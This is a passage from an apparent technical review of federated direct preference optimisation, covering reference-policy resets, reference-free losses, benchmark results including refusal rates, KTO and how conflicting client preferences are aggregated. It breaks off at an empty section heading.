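π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(n × r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference policy and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the policy that a single run would produce with β divided by n. Take the earlier example with two responses, in which A had a reward of 0.1 and started at 25%. One cycle at β = 0.1 raises A to 47.5%, and a second raises it to 71%, just as halving β did. After ten cycles, A accounts for 99.99% of responses. Real training stops short of the optimum between resets, so the effect would be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

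Jiang and colleagues also define a second measure, which records how far the KL penalty has shifted from its original baseline. For client i in round t, it is

δ = KL(π_i ‖ π_ref,t) − KL(π_i ‖ π_ref,0).

With a frozen reference policy, the two terms are equal and δ is always zero. Immediately after a reset, the first term is zero, so δ is minus the policy's distance from the original reference policy. By this measure, resets cause the shift they are supposed to limit.

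Resets are easier to justify when the clients also collect new pairs, because the new reference policy is then the model that wrote the responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* describes an iterative procedure that splits the preference data into three successive parts, so the model does not train on the same pairs in every stage. However, Razin and colleagues note that repeated training of this kind often starts from a model that is already fairly well aligned. Such a model may write two acceptable refusals to the same prompt, and pairs like these caused the displacement in their experiment.

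Jiang and colleagues tested resetting the reference policy in an appendix, but the evidence is very limited. They trained adapters on a 16-million-parameter network without pretrained weights, using 120 preference pairs and five simulated clients. Such a model has almost no instruction-following ability to lose, and they did not measure it. Over 50 rounds, resetting every four rounds reduced the federated loss to about 0.62, while it stayed near 0.69 without resets. In the version without a server, clients with frozen reference policies did better. They reached about 0.55, the lowest loss of any distributed method, while clients that periodically reset theirs to an average of their neighbours' models stayed near 0.69.

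These losses may not be comparable. If the loss uses the latest reference policy, a method with frequent resets can have a loss near 0.69 however much the model has learned, because the DPO loss is 0.693 whenever the policy equals its reference policy. The other measure in the appendix, the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin relative to the initial reference policy, avoids this problem. Without added privacy noise, the two serverless versions had similar results on this measure, despite the large difference in loss. The experiment therefore gives little reason to abandon a frozen reference policy.

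### Experiments with other values of β and other reference policies

The federated experiments do not establish how the reference policy affects instruction-following. Zhu and colleagues varied β but measured preference accuracy rather than instruction-following, and Jiang and colleagues changed the reference policy in a model too small to test the effect. The most relevant results come from training on pooled data.

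*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, each serving as its own reference policy. It tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's responses to instructions with those of a fixed competitor. Lowering β, which weakens the constraint, generally improved the results until the constraint became too weak. This supports a modest version of the claim by Ye and colleagues. Some restraint is useful, but more does not always improve instruction-following, since people also judge how good the responses are.

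The best value of β depends on the task. *TrueBrief* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write faithful summaries and tried values from 0.2 to 0.6. The faithfulness score ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651, peaking at 0.5, and measures of overlap with model summaries barely changed. A federation could choose β in a small central trial on public data before involving its clients, though a different value might work better on their data.

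Other methods drop the reference policy. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires the preferred one to lead by a fixed amount. ORPO combines instruction tuning on the preferred response with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses. Jiang and colleagues recommend both for federations because a method without a reference policy cannot have reference drift, but they tested neither. SimPO divides by response length, so differences in response length between clients are more likely to be a problem than the differences in prompt length that they warn could affect it.

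Removing the reference policy from DPO's loss changes only the weights of the preference pairs in the gradient, which suggests that removal is less dangerous than it would be if the reference policy held the model in place. Suppose the initial model makes the dispreferred response e¹⁰ times as likely as the preferred one. At β = 0.1, DPO gives this pair an initial weight of 0.5. The same loss without a reference policy gives it 0.73, and gives 0.27 to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by the same factor, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains the appeal of reference-free losses in similar terms, since they depend on whether the model itself makes the preferred response more likely, which is what matters when it generates text.

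Methods without a reference policy can protect instruction-following in other ways. The SLiC-HF loss, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, has one part that separates the preferred response from the dispreferred one and another that raises the probability of a good response, such as one from the instruction-tuning data. Unlike DPO's reference policy, the second part pulls the model towards known good behaviour. SLiC-HF would suit a federation well if the server could give all clients the same public set of instruction-tuning examples. Saving memory is the usual argument for dropping the reference policy, but it matters less here because clients with LoRA adapters don't need a second copy of the model.

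*Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a model that has already been through preference training as the reference policy, instead of the instruction-tuned model. The policy being trained still starts from its usual initial model, so its margins no longer begin at zero. Pairs that the reference policy learned well start with negative margins and get more weight, while pairs that it failed to learn, perhaps because their labels are wrong, get less. For the same amount of computation, this gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 than the usual reference policy. It worked best when the reference policy had trained on the same pairs as the policy being trained.

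This result suggests that the reference policy doesn't have to be the instruction-tuned model to preserve instruction-following, and that much of its practical value comes from how it weights the pairs. A federation could apply the method by running FedDPO once, then using the resulting model as the frozen reference policy for a second run that starts from the original model. All clients would still share one reference policy, so no drift would arise, but they would have to train twice.

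## How well has federated DPO worked in experiments?

The main tests of federated DPO used models of about 7 billion parameters. It usually improved the instruction-tuned starting model and outperformed one client training alone, but most of the gains were modest. None of these tests compared federated DPO with ordinary DPO on the pooled data, so they don't show how much performance is lost by keeping the clients' preference pairs separate.

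### The first experiments

In the first experiments, Ye and colleagues used an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model and five clients, two of which trained in each round. They randomly divided two datasets among the clients, UltraFeedback, whose pairs are about helpfulness, and HH-RLHF, whose pairs also cover harmlessness. For comparison, one client trained alone for 1,000 steps on its fifth of the data.

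The experiments used three benchmarks to measure helpfulness. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a language model, usually GPT-4, scores the answers out of 10. Vicuna Bench works the same way but without follow-ups. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would get 25% right. It is mainly a check that preference training has not reduced the model's knowledge.

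Two other benchmarks measured harmlessness. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. A program counts refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, so it can miss an unusually worded refusal. In HHH (helpful, honest, harmless), the model chooses between two answers to each question. Ye and colleagues used the questions about harmlessness.

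The experiments compared FedAvg with FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedAvgM. SCAFFOLD corrects each client's gradients for their estimated difference from the average gradient across clients. FedAvgM adds momentum at the server, so each update of the shared model continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The table shows most of the results.

| Model | UltraFeedback: MMLU | UltraFeedback: Vicuna | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench | HH-RLHF: AdvBench refusals | HH-RLHF: HHH | HH-RLHF: MT-Bench |
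|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.85 | 7.825 | 4.050 | 15.58% | 67.24% | 4.050 |
| One client alone | 36.02 | 8.288 | 4.346 | 31.35% | 74.14% | 4.101 |
| FedAvg | 37.14 | 8.444 | 4.516 | 39.04% | 75.86% | 4.201 |
| FedProx | 37.44 | 8.238 | 4.463 | 19.23% | 72.41% | 4.119 |
| SCAFFOLD | 38.58 | 8.369 | 4.163 | 44.81% | 75.86% | 4.219 |
| FedAvgM | 37.36 | 8.381 | 4.388 | 42.88% | 77.59% | 4.220 |

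FedAvg did better than the single client in every column, most clearly in refusals. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, the initial uncensored model refused 81, the single client's model 163 and the FedAvg model 203. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the single client's model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of steps, while the FedAvg model declined. Federated DPO made the model safer, but the FedAvg model still failed to refuse about three requests in five.

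The other gains are smaller than they look. Every HHH score in the table is a multiple of 1/58, which suggests the test had 58 questions. If so, FedAvg beat the single client by one question. On MT-Bench, after training on UltraFeedback, FedAvg averaged 5.050 on the opening questions and the single client averaged 5.000, a difference of four points in total over 80 questions. Most of the improvement came from the follow-up questions, where the average rose from 3.684 to 3.975.

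Ye and colleagues write that all the federated algorithms beat local training by a single client on all five UltraFeedback measures, three of which are MT-Bench scores (opening questions, follow-ups and their average). In their results, only FedAvg did so. Local training beat FedAvgM on one measure, FedProx on two and SCAFFOLD on three. On MT-Bench's opening questions, SCAFFOLD scored slightly below the model that had no preference training (4.813 against 4.863).

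The paper's most striking claim is that federated instruction tuning, which used no preference pairs, produced a model better than GPT-4 at judging the sentiment of financial news.

### Possible reasons for the gain over a single client

Two clients took part in each round, so the federated run used more data than the single-client run and processed twice as many pairs in total. On UltraFeedback, the single client went through its roughly 12,400 pairs 2.6 times, while the federated run used each pair about once. The gain over the single client could therefore come from more varied data, from more computation, or from averaging two models each round, which reduces the noise in the updates.

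On HH-RLHF, the single client had about 32,200 pairs and used each about once. It could have doubled its computation without partners by training on batches of 64 pairs instead of 32, and this might have closed part of the gap in refusals. Access to other clients' data is a benefit of joining a federation, but measuring that benefit requires holding the amount of computation fixed.

A run on the pooled data, again with batches of 64, would have shown how much performance was lost by training federatedly. The loss may well have been small here, because Ye and colleagues split the data at random, so all five clients had similar pairs and their preferences didn't conflict. Averaging is easiest under these conditions, and the results are little guide to how well it works when clients disagree.

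Ye and colleagues also report one score per method, with no spread across repeated runs. A gap of 40 refusals out of 520 is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, but a second training run could still give a noticeably different number. Differences of 0.1 on MT-Bench could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-4 supplied the scores behind the UltraFeedback labels and is also the usual judge on MT-Bench and Vicuna, so higher scores on these benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback may partly show that the model learned GPT-4's preferences.

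The MMLU and MT-Bench scores did not drop much under FedAvg. This may be because the reference policy preserved instruction-following, but the scores do not show that it was the cause.

### Preference pairs from real users

*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provided a more realistic test by splitting the data by user instead of at random. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Dropping users with fewer than five votes left 747 clients with 9,508 pairs, an average of 13 each. Most of these users tended to prefer the longer answer, but some did so much more often than others.

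The initial model was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and only a small fraction of clients took part in each round. With FedAvg, the score on MT-Bench's opening questions rose from 3.96 to 4.44, and the Vicuna score rose from 6.31 to 7.06. When two randomly chosen users each trained alone, their models averaged 4.12 on the MT-Bench questions and 6.62 on Vicuna. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 9.4% to between 11% and 16% with most of the federated algorithms.

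The model's MMLU score fell from 40.41 to 39.70 with FedAvg and to 38.26 when users trained alone. It also fell with the other federated algorithms, by at most 0.9 points, so the model lost a little knowledge in preference training, as measured by this test. Ye, Ge and colleagues state that the federated algorithms consistently beat local training. This is nearly right, but FedYogi only tied with local training on Vicuna.

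FedAvg's advantage over training alone was larger here than in the first experiments, at 0.44 points on Vicuna against 0.16. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different data and initial models, but the larger advantage makes sense. A user with 13 pairs has almost nothing to train on, whereas a client with 12,400 can already train a decent model alone. Federated DPO is probably most useful when many clients have a little data each, but it is also hardest to run then, because such clients are usually individuals with phones or laptops.

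The experiment trained the model on the preferences of 747 real users, but no benchmark measured whether those users would prefer the new model's answers. The results therefore show that the users' votes improved the model by the standards of an automated judge, but not that they aligned it with the users. Holding back a few of each user's existing preference pairs and measuring the model's preference accuracy on them would have been a more direct test.

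### Learning from single ratings with KTO

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but people who use a chatbot more often rate one response at a time, with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from such ratings. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related method, gives the loss for a single response as

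λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) if the response is desirable,

λ_U × σ(β(s − z₀)) if it is undesirable.

Here s is the response's log-ratio, the same quantity that DPO uses, and z₀ is a baseline that estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference policy overall. The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for having many more ratings of one kind than the other. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 0 and both weights are 1, each response starts with a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.450 for a desirable response whose log-ratio reaches +2, and to 0.426 for an undesirable one whose log-ratio reaches −3. KTO compares each response with the baseline, so unlike DPO it doesn't need paired responses.

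*KTO* (2024) reports that, with pooled data, KTO did about as well as DPO for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters after instruction tuning, even though a single rating carries less information than a comparison.

In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) compared DPO with KTO on Alpaca-7B, using Chatbot Arena votes grouped by user and the seven federated algorithms from *FedLLM-Bench*. For KTO, they split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. In a second version, they also shuffled these responses among the clients, so the two responses to a prompt usually ended up with different clients and DPO could not be used. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained to grade answers, scored the answers to MT-Bench's opening questions and to the Vicuna questions. The table shows the averages over the seven algorithms.

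| Training | MT-Bench, opening questions | Vicuna | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.51 | 7.51 | 9.6% |
| DPO | 8.03 | 7.86 | 11.8% |
| KTO | 8.39 | 8.33 | 13.9% |
| KTO, shuffled responses | 8.25 | 8.31 | 14.7% |

KTO beat DPO with every algorithm on every benchmark, 21 comparisons in all, and its shuffled version won 20. Spadea and Seneviratne did not repeat any run, but having seven separate pairs of runs largely compensates for this. If the two losses were equally good, KTO would lead in all seven pairs on a given benchmark only about 1 time in 128. A different learning rate or β might still narrow the gap, and a single judge scored all the conversational answers.

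The shuffled experiment shows that KTO works when no client has both responses to a prompt. KTO therefore looks like a better choice than DPO for a federation that collects ordinary thumbs up and down, and the rest of the training round stays the same. The experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that KTO copes well with differences between clients, because shuffling removes most of those differences by giving each client a random sample of everybody's ratings instead of one person's.

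The two tests on Chatbot Arena data also ranked the federated algorithms differently. Both trained Alpaca-7B with DPO on votes grouped by user. On MT-Bench's opening questions, FedAvgM came first of the seven in *FedLLM-Bench* and last in the later test. FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam, which adjust the size of the server's update separately for each parameter, took the bottom three places in *FedLLM-Bench* and the top three in the later test. The later test used a different judge and did not compress the base model to 8 bits, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. These rankings are a poor basis for choosing an algorithm, and plain FedAvg is a reasonable default.

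Federated DPO can also make a model worse. In the later test, the model trained with DPO and FedAvgM refused 45 of the 520 AdvBench requests, five fewer than before preference training. As with Gemma-2B in the summarisation test by Wu and colleagues, the cause may be training on text the model did not generate, since most of the answers that Chatbot Arena's visitors compared came from models other than Alpaca-7B.

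### Small-scale tests of convergence

Jiang asked a narrower question, namely whether training settles down and how fast. He proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the average squared size of the shared loss's gradient is at most a sum of four terms. Without their constants, these are

1/(ητT), ηv/m, η²τκ² and η²τ²v/m.

η is the learning rate, τ the number of local steps per round, T the number of rounds and m the number of clients in each round. The noise from using random batches is v, and κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ. The term 1/(ητT) shrinks as the clients do more work. The term ηv/m shrinks when more clients take part, because their noise averages out. The two terms with η² reflect client drift and grow with the number of local steps.

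Jiang trained the small DistilGPT2 model with five clients that held 120 pairs each. He ran 80 rounds with three random seeds and measured the size of the gradient at the end. On pairs from Reddit, increasing the local steps per round from one to six reduced the final gradient from about 0.87 to 0.04, and increasing the clients per round from one to five reduced it from about 0.56 to 0.10. On HH-RLHF, more local steps again reduced the gradient, but five clients per round did no better than three (0.67 against 0.65).

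Six local steps also beat one at learning rates 100 and 1,000 times higher, so the experiments never reached the point where client drift outweighs the benefit of extra local work. A federation still has to find that point by trial. The proof assumes plain gradient steps and a much simpler kind of policy, while the experiments used AdamW and a neural network, so their agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the formula.

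Unlike the larger tests, this one included DPO on pooled data, and the pooled run did worst. However, it used 4 pairs per step, while the five clients together used 20, and Jiang attributes the result to this difference, so it is not evidence that federated DPO is better. Jiang and Sarkar found the same pattern in October 2026 with almost the same set-up, and they acknowledge that the pooled run is "not an oracle", meaning that it does not show the best achievable result. A pooled run with 20 pairs per step would have taken little compute and been much more informative.

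A small gradient is also a poor sign of quality in DPO. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin get little weight, so a model that has memorised its training pairs also has a small gradient. With five clients, three local steps and batches of four, Jiang's federation went through its 600 pairs about eight times, so the model had some opportunity to memorise them. Jiang and Sarkar also report preference accuracy of about 75% for the pooled run and higher for the federated runs, but they measured it on the training pairs. Neither paper tested whether the models wrote better answers.

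### Scale and deployment

None of these experiments trained a model with more than about 7 billion parameters, and the two newest used a model with 82 million. The 7-billion-parameter models were early ones with a lot of room for improvement. A current model that already refuses most harmful requests and answers well might gain less from the same preference pairs, or need pairs that are harder to collect.

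The preference loss is unlikely to be the obstacle to federated DPO on larger models, since developers routinely use DPO on such models with pooled data. Memory on the client's machine is a more obvious obstacle. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter before training starts, which nearly fills the largest version of the A100 processor that Ye and colleagues used. Time matters less, because they found that 100 rounds took each client one to two hours on a single processor, and many organisations would accept even ten times that.

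None of the papers reports a real deployment. In all of them, the researchers held every client's data and simulated the federation. The *FedLLM-Bench* users, for instance, voted on a public website and never ran any training. These simulations don't include clients that drop out, run different hardware or return their updates late.

Late updates may be a serious problem. Jiang simulated clients that started their local steps from a shared model up to two or five rounds old. Training slowed considerably on the Reddit pairs and made almost no progress in 80 rounds on HH-RLHF, which was worse than his theory predicted. He used one very small model with a low learning rate, so a larger federation might tolerate delays better. Until someone tests that, it is safer for the server to wait for all the clients in a round or discard late updates.

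## What does the shared model learn when clients disagree?

FedDPO produces one policy for all clients, so it cannot satisfy everyone when clients rank the same two responses in opposite ways. Training settles where the opposing gradients balance, which depends on how many preference pairs each side holds. With a small β, even a moderate majority of the pairs makes the model give the majority's response almost every time.

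### Two clients with opposite preferences

Suppose a hospital and a small clinic both compare a brief answer, A, with a detailed one, B. The hospital holds 75% of the pairs and always prefers A. The clinic holds the other 25% and always prefers B. If h is the margin of A over B, the loss on all the pairs together is

−0.75 × log σ(h) − 0.25 × log σ(−h).

Training starts at h = 0, where every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the hospital's larger number of pairs pushes h up. As h grows, weight shifts from the hospital's pairs to the clinic's. The two sides balance when σ(h) = 0.75, or h = log 3 ≈ 1.10. At that point, each of the clinic's pairs has three times the weight of one of the hospital's, which offsets the hospital having three times as many pairs.

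The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, so the odds of A over B change by a factor of 3^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A rather than B if the reference policy gives each half the time.

| Share of pairs that prefer A | h | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98.3% | 69.2% | 60% |
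| 75% | 1.10 | 99.998% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9999% | 98.8% | 90% |

The model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the labels only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the clinic's staff would almost never see the kind of answer they asked for. Training also doubles the clinic's own DPO loss, from 0.693 to 1.386. The hospital's loss falls to 0.288 and the combined loss falls to 0.562, so training would appear to progress steadily if the server tracked only the combined loss.

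*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when groups disagree. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". A 51% majority would then have the same effect on the policy as unanimity.

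These figures describe the end point of training, and a short run may stop well before it. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked the margins on majority and minority preferences separately during DPO on pooled data. It found that DPO did poorly on the minority's preferences, as the example predicts.

### Dataset size as voting power

FedAvg weights clients by their number of preference pairs, so clients with more pairs have more influence on the shared model. This is hard to defend as a rule for settling disagreements. The hospital may have more pairs because it treats more patients, but it may also have started labelling earlier or hired more annotators.

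A client's influence on a disputed question depends more on how many of its pairs concern that question than on how many pairs it has in total. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 pairs and the clinic 1,000, but only 200 of the hospital's pairs compare brief answers with detailed ones, while 600 of the clinic's do. The clinic then has 75% of the relevant pairs, and its preference prevails. Neither client would know this split in advance, and the server cannot calculate it because the pairs stay with the clients.

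### How DPO pools different values

With more than two responses, the result also depends on which responses the clients compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when the labels depend on something the model cannot observe, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the learned rewards rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response.

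The Borda count doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant would produce an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of labels would favour leaving it out. At β = 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of leaving it out by about a million.

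Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also found that the learned ranking does match this one if disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind for every response. Clients with small, unsystematic differences in taste may therefore pool their preferences without much harm.

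*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to DPO. In the limit of unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives in the dataset, so changing the mix of alternatives can change which response ranks highest. In one example, two equally common types of user disagree about responses 1 and 2, and both find response 3 acceptable. Response 2 has the highest average reward. DPO favours it when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but favours response 1 at 4%. In a federation, each client chooses which responses to compare, so clients can influence the result through that choice as well as through how many labels they provide.

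DPO can also favour a mediocre response. Another example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. With these rewards and β = 0.1, DPO makes a medium summary only about 14% more likely relative to either alternative. The larger loss comes from not training on the average reward, which would make long and short summaries each about 28 times more likely relative to medium ones.

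Clients may also gain from reporting false preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, because the Borda count is open to tactical voting. Suppose client 1 has 60% of the pairs and ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, while client 2 has 40% and ranks them B, A, C. Honest labels give A an average score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.7, so A wins. If client 2 claims to prefer C to A, A's score falls to 0.6 and B wins. The server would never see the false labels, and even if it did, they would look like an honest difference of opinion.

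### Other ways to weight clients

Weighting clients equally would stop the hospital from outweighing the clinic. Their gradients would cancel at h = 0, where the model keeps the reference policy's odds between the two answers. This still favours the answer the reference policy prefers, so if that policy gives detailed answers 90% of the time, the trained model will too. Equal weights also give a client with 13 noisy labels as much influence as one with 12,000 careful ones, and an organisation could gain influence by registering each of its departments as a separate client.

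One compromise is to weight each client by the square root of its dataset size. The hospital's weight would then be 1.73 times the clinic's instead of three times, but the odds at β = 0.1 would still shift by a factor of 243. Any unequal weighting produces a large shift when β is small, so a federation that wants the model to give both answers must also change β or the loss.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes such a change, called Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO does two jobs: it favours responses that were likely under the reference policy, and it favours variety in the policy's responses. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives each job its own setting. If α is the weight on variety and λ the weight on the reference policy, the optimal policy is proportional to

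π_ref(y | x)^(λ/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α).

With α = 1, a 75 to 25 split in the labels shifts the odds by a factor of only 3. But if λ stays at 0.1, the exponent on the reference policy falls to 0.1, and a good response that was 600 times as likely as a bad one becomes only about twice as likely. Raising λ to 1 avoids this but brings back ordinary DPO with β = 1. More variety therefore weakens either the reference policy's protection or the effect of preference training.

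Preference pairs do not show which client is worst off in terms of reward, which makes it hard to train a shared model to protect that client. Adding 10 to all of one client's rewards leaves its choices unchanged but could change which client appears to have the lowest reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, such as the average, ranks responses consistently for every set of rewards that fits the data. Adding a constant to one client's rewards shifts the average for all responses equally, so their order does not change.

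The server could instead minimise the highest DPO loss among the clients, which is well defined. In the example, this again gives h = 0, because moving in either direction raises one client's loss. The result would be the same if 99 clients preferred A and one preferred B, so any client can block a change it disagrees with. Careless labels would also give a client a high loss that training cannot reduce, so the server would keep giving that client extra weight.

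*RE-PO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7 to 41.1. The method judged most annotators reliable and discounted the labels of a sizeable minority. This is a clear improvement if those annotators were careless, but if they sincerely disagreed, the method has further reduced their influence, and a benchmark with a single automated judge would not measure that harm.

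Maximising the average reward would account for how strongly clients feel, and a federation has some of the information this requires. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that knowing which labels come from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. Pooling labels anonymously discards that link, but a client that is a single person still has it. A hospital whose staff disagree would have to record who made each choice. Even if every type of user labels every pair, the loss that leads to the best policy for the average reward uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The paper proves that no loss with this guarantee can use the others. Training a separate reward model for each type makes use of those pairs but takes more resources.

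### Conflict and client drift

Conflict between clients' preferences is easy to confuse with client drift, which comes from clients taking several local steps between averages. If one developer held all the pairs, the drift would disappear but the conflict would remain. In their position paper, Jiang and colleagues use the term "client drift" for conflict, where clients' gradients point in opposite directions and the averaged model satisfies none of them well.

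The hospital and clinic example shows how conflict and drift interact. In a simplified version, the margin h is the only trained parameter and clients take plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 1. With one local step per round, the shared margin settles at log 3, or 1.10, as it would on pooled data. With ten, it settles at about 1.45, of which 1.10 is due to conflict and 0.35 to drift. At β = 0.1, the odds then shift by a factor of nearly 2 million instead of 59,049. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten local steps give a margin of about 1.11, so the drift almost vanishes but the conflict remains.

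Drift favours the larger client, the hospital, in this example because of how DPO weights pairs. Each round starts from a model that goes against the clinic's preference, so the clinic's pairs start with a weight of 0.81. This falls to 0.13 by the tenth step as the local model moves towards the clinic's preference. The hospital's weight falls only from 0.19 to 0.07, so the extra steps reduce the clinic's influence more than the hospital's. A real network has many more parameters and may behave differently.

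Clients can also drift without any conflict. Suppose one client labels medical questions and another legal ones, and both would agree on every pair. Their local steps may still move the parameters in different directions, but as the model learns both sets of pairs, both gradients shrink, and so does the difference between them. For the hospital and the clinic, by contrast, the gradients with respect to h are −σ(−h) and σ(h), which always differ by exactly 1, so training can't reduce the difference.

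### Jiang's convergence bound

In the paper with the small DistilGPT2 tests, Jiang also analysed how differences between clients affect training. His main quantity is κ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between the clients' gradients and the gradient of the shared loss. The limit must hold for all parameter values, so the theory treats lasting conflict and temporary differences between topics the same way.

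The analysis assumes a log-linear policy, which scores each option with a weighted sum of fixed features and trains only the weights, whereas a neural network also learns its features. Jiang uses the simpler policy to obtain explicit constants, and argues that the reasoning extends to networks whose log-probabilities and gradients change smoothly enough. He also assumes that random batches give the right gradient on average, and that the connection between two steps of a response fades quickly as they get farther apart.

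In full, the bound also involves D, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and M, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. With learning rate η, τ local steps per round, T rounds, m clients per round and batch noise v, the average squared size of the shared gradient is at most

2D/(ητT) + 8Mηv/m + 16M²η²τκ² + 16M²η²τ²v/m.

| Term | Source | Effect of doubling η | Effect of doubling τ | Effect of doubling m |
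|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D/(ητT) | Progress still to make | halves | halves | none |
| 8Mηv/m | Batch noise | doubles | none | halves |
| 16M²η²τκ² | Differences between clients | quadruples | doubles | none |
| 16M²η²τ²v/m | Noise built up over local steps | quadruples | quadruples | halves |

A lower learning rate η reduces the last three terms but slows progress. If η is proportional to 1/√T, halving the bound on the squared gradient takes about four times as many rounds.

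The theorem also requires the learning rate η to be at most 1/(8Mτ), or lower when few clients take part. If η is already at this limit, doubling the number of local steps τ means halving η, so the first term doesn't improve. In theory, then, extra local steps speed up training only when η is well below the limit, which Jiang believes was the case in his experiments. M grows in proportion to response length, so longer responses also require a lower learning rate.

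The proof does not fully support the theorem. Its last explicit inequality contains the term 2κ², which does not shrink with the learning rate η. Jiang replaces this term with the theorem's κ² term and some batch noise, and justifies the step by choosing a small η. But both replacements approach zero as η does, so they cannot bound a fixed 2κ². The fixed term probably reflects a loose proof rather than a limit of the algorithm, because FedAvg with one full gradient step per client is ordinary gradient descent on the shared loss. It is still sensible to limit local steps and the learning rate when clients differ, but the exact formula needs a better proof.

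The proof also weights all clients equally, although the algorithm weights them by dataset size. For the hospital and the clinic, the proof therefore covers training that ends at h = 0, while the algorithm's target is h = log 3.

### Lower bounds and stale updates

Jiang also gives lower bounds meant to show that no algorithm can avoid the effects of client differences and noise. The bound for client differences is proportional to τκ²/m. In his example, two equal groups of clients have quadratic losses, with the minimum at α for one group and −α for the other. When the server samples only a few clients, it may draw more from one group and move the model toward that group's minimum, and more local steps make the move larger.

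This effect is real, but the claim about all algorithms is too strong. If clients in the same example took one step per round with a gradually falling learning rate, the shared gradient would approach zero. The lower bound also conflicts with the main theorem, whose terms can all shrink to zero over a long enough run. Jiang only sketches the argument, which relies on a fixed learning rate.

The theory adds a penalty proportional to the maximum delay when clients start from an old shared model. With Jiang's estimate of how far the model moves per round, this penalty contains the cube of the learning rate, η³, which was 10⁻¹² in his experiments. Yet delays of a few rounds badly slowed those experiments. The way the server combines stale models may explain the discrepancy. Suppose a shared parameter rises from 0.10 to 0.14 while a client trains from the old value and raises its own copy to 0.12.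 In the paper's formula, the server averages the clients' models, so this client pulls the parameter back towards 0.12. If the client instead uploaded its change of +0.02, the server could add it to the current value and keep the other clients' progress. The two methods give the same result only when every client starts from the latest model.

### What a stationary point leaves open

Theorems of this kind show that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the shared loss is zero, but we can infer very little from this about whether clients are satisfied. In Jiang's quadratic example, the shared gradient is zero halfway between the two groups' optima, where every client is still a distance α from its own optimum. With weights of 75% and 25%, the stationary point is 0.5α from the larger group's optimum and 1.5α from the smaller group's.

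In the DPO example with equal weights, the shared gradient on the disputed pairs is zero before training begins, so an untrained model would appear to have converged on them. A small shared gradient can therefore mean either that the model has learned what all the clients agree on, or that the clients' gradients cancel and it has learned nothing.

A better test would report results for each client. Jiang and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of the worst-served client and the gap between the best and worst groups. At the FedDPO optimum, accuracy would be 100% for the hospital and 0% for the clinic, but the average weighted by dataset size would be 75%.

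### Measured effects of client differences

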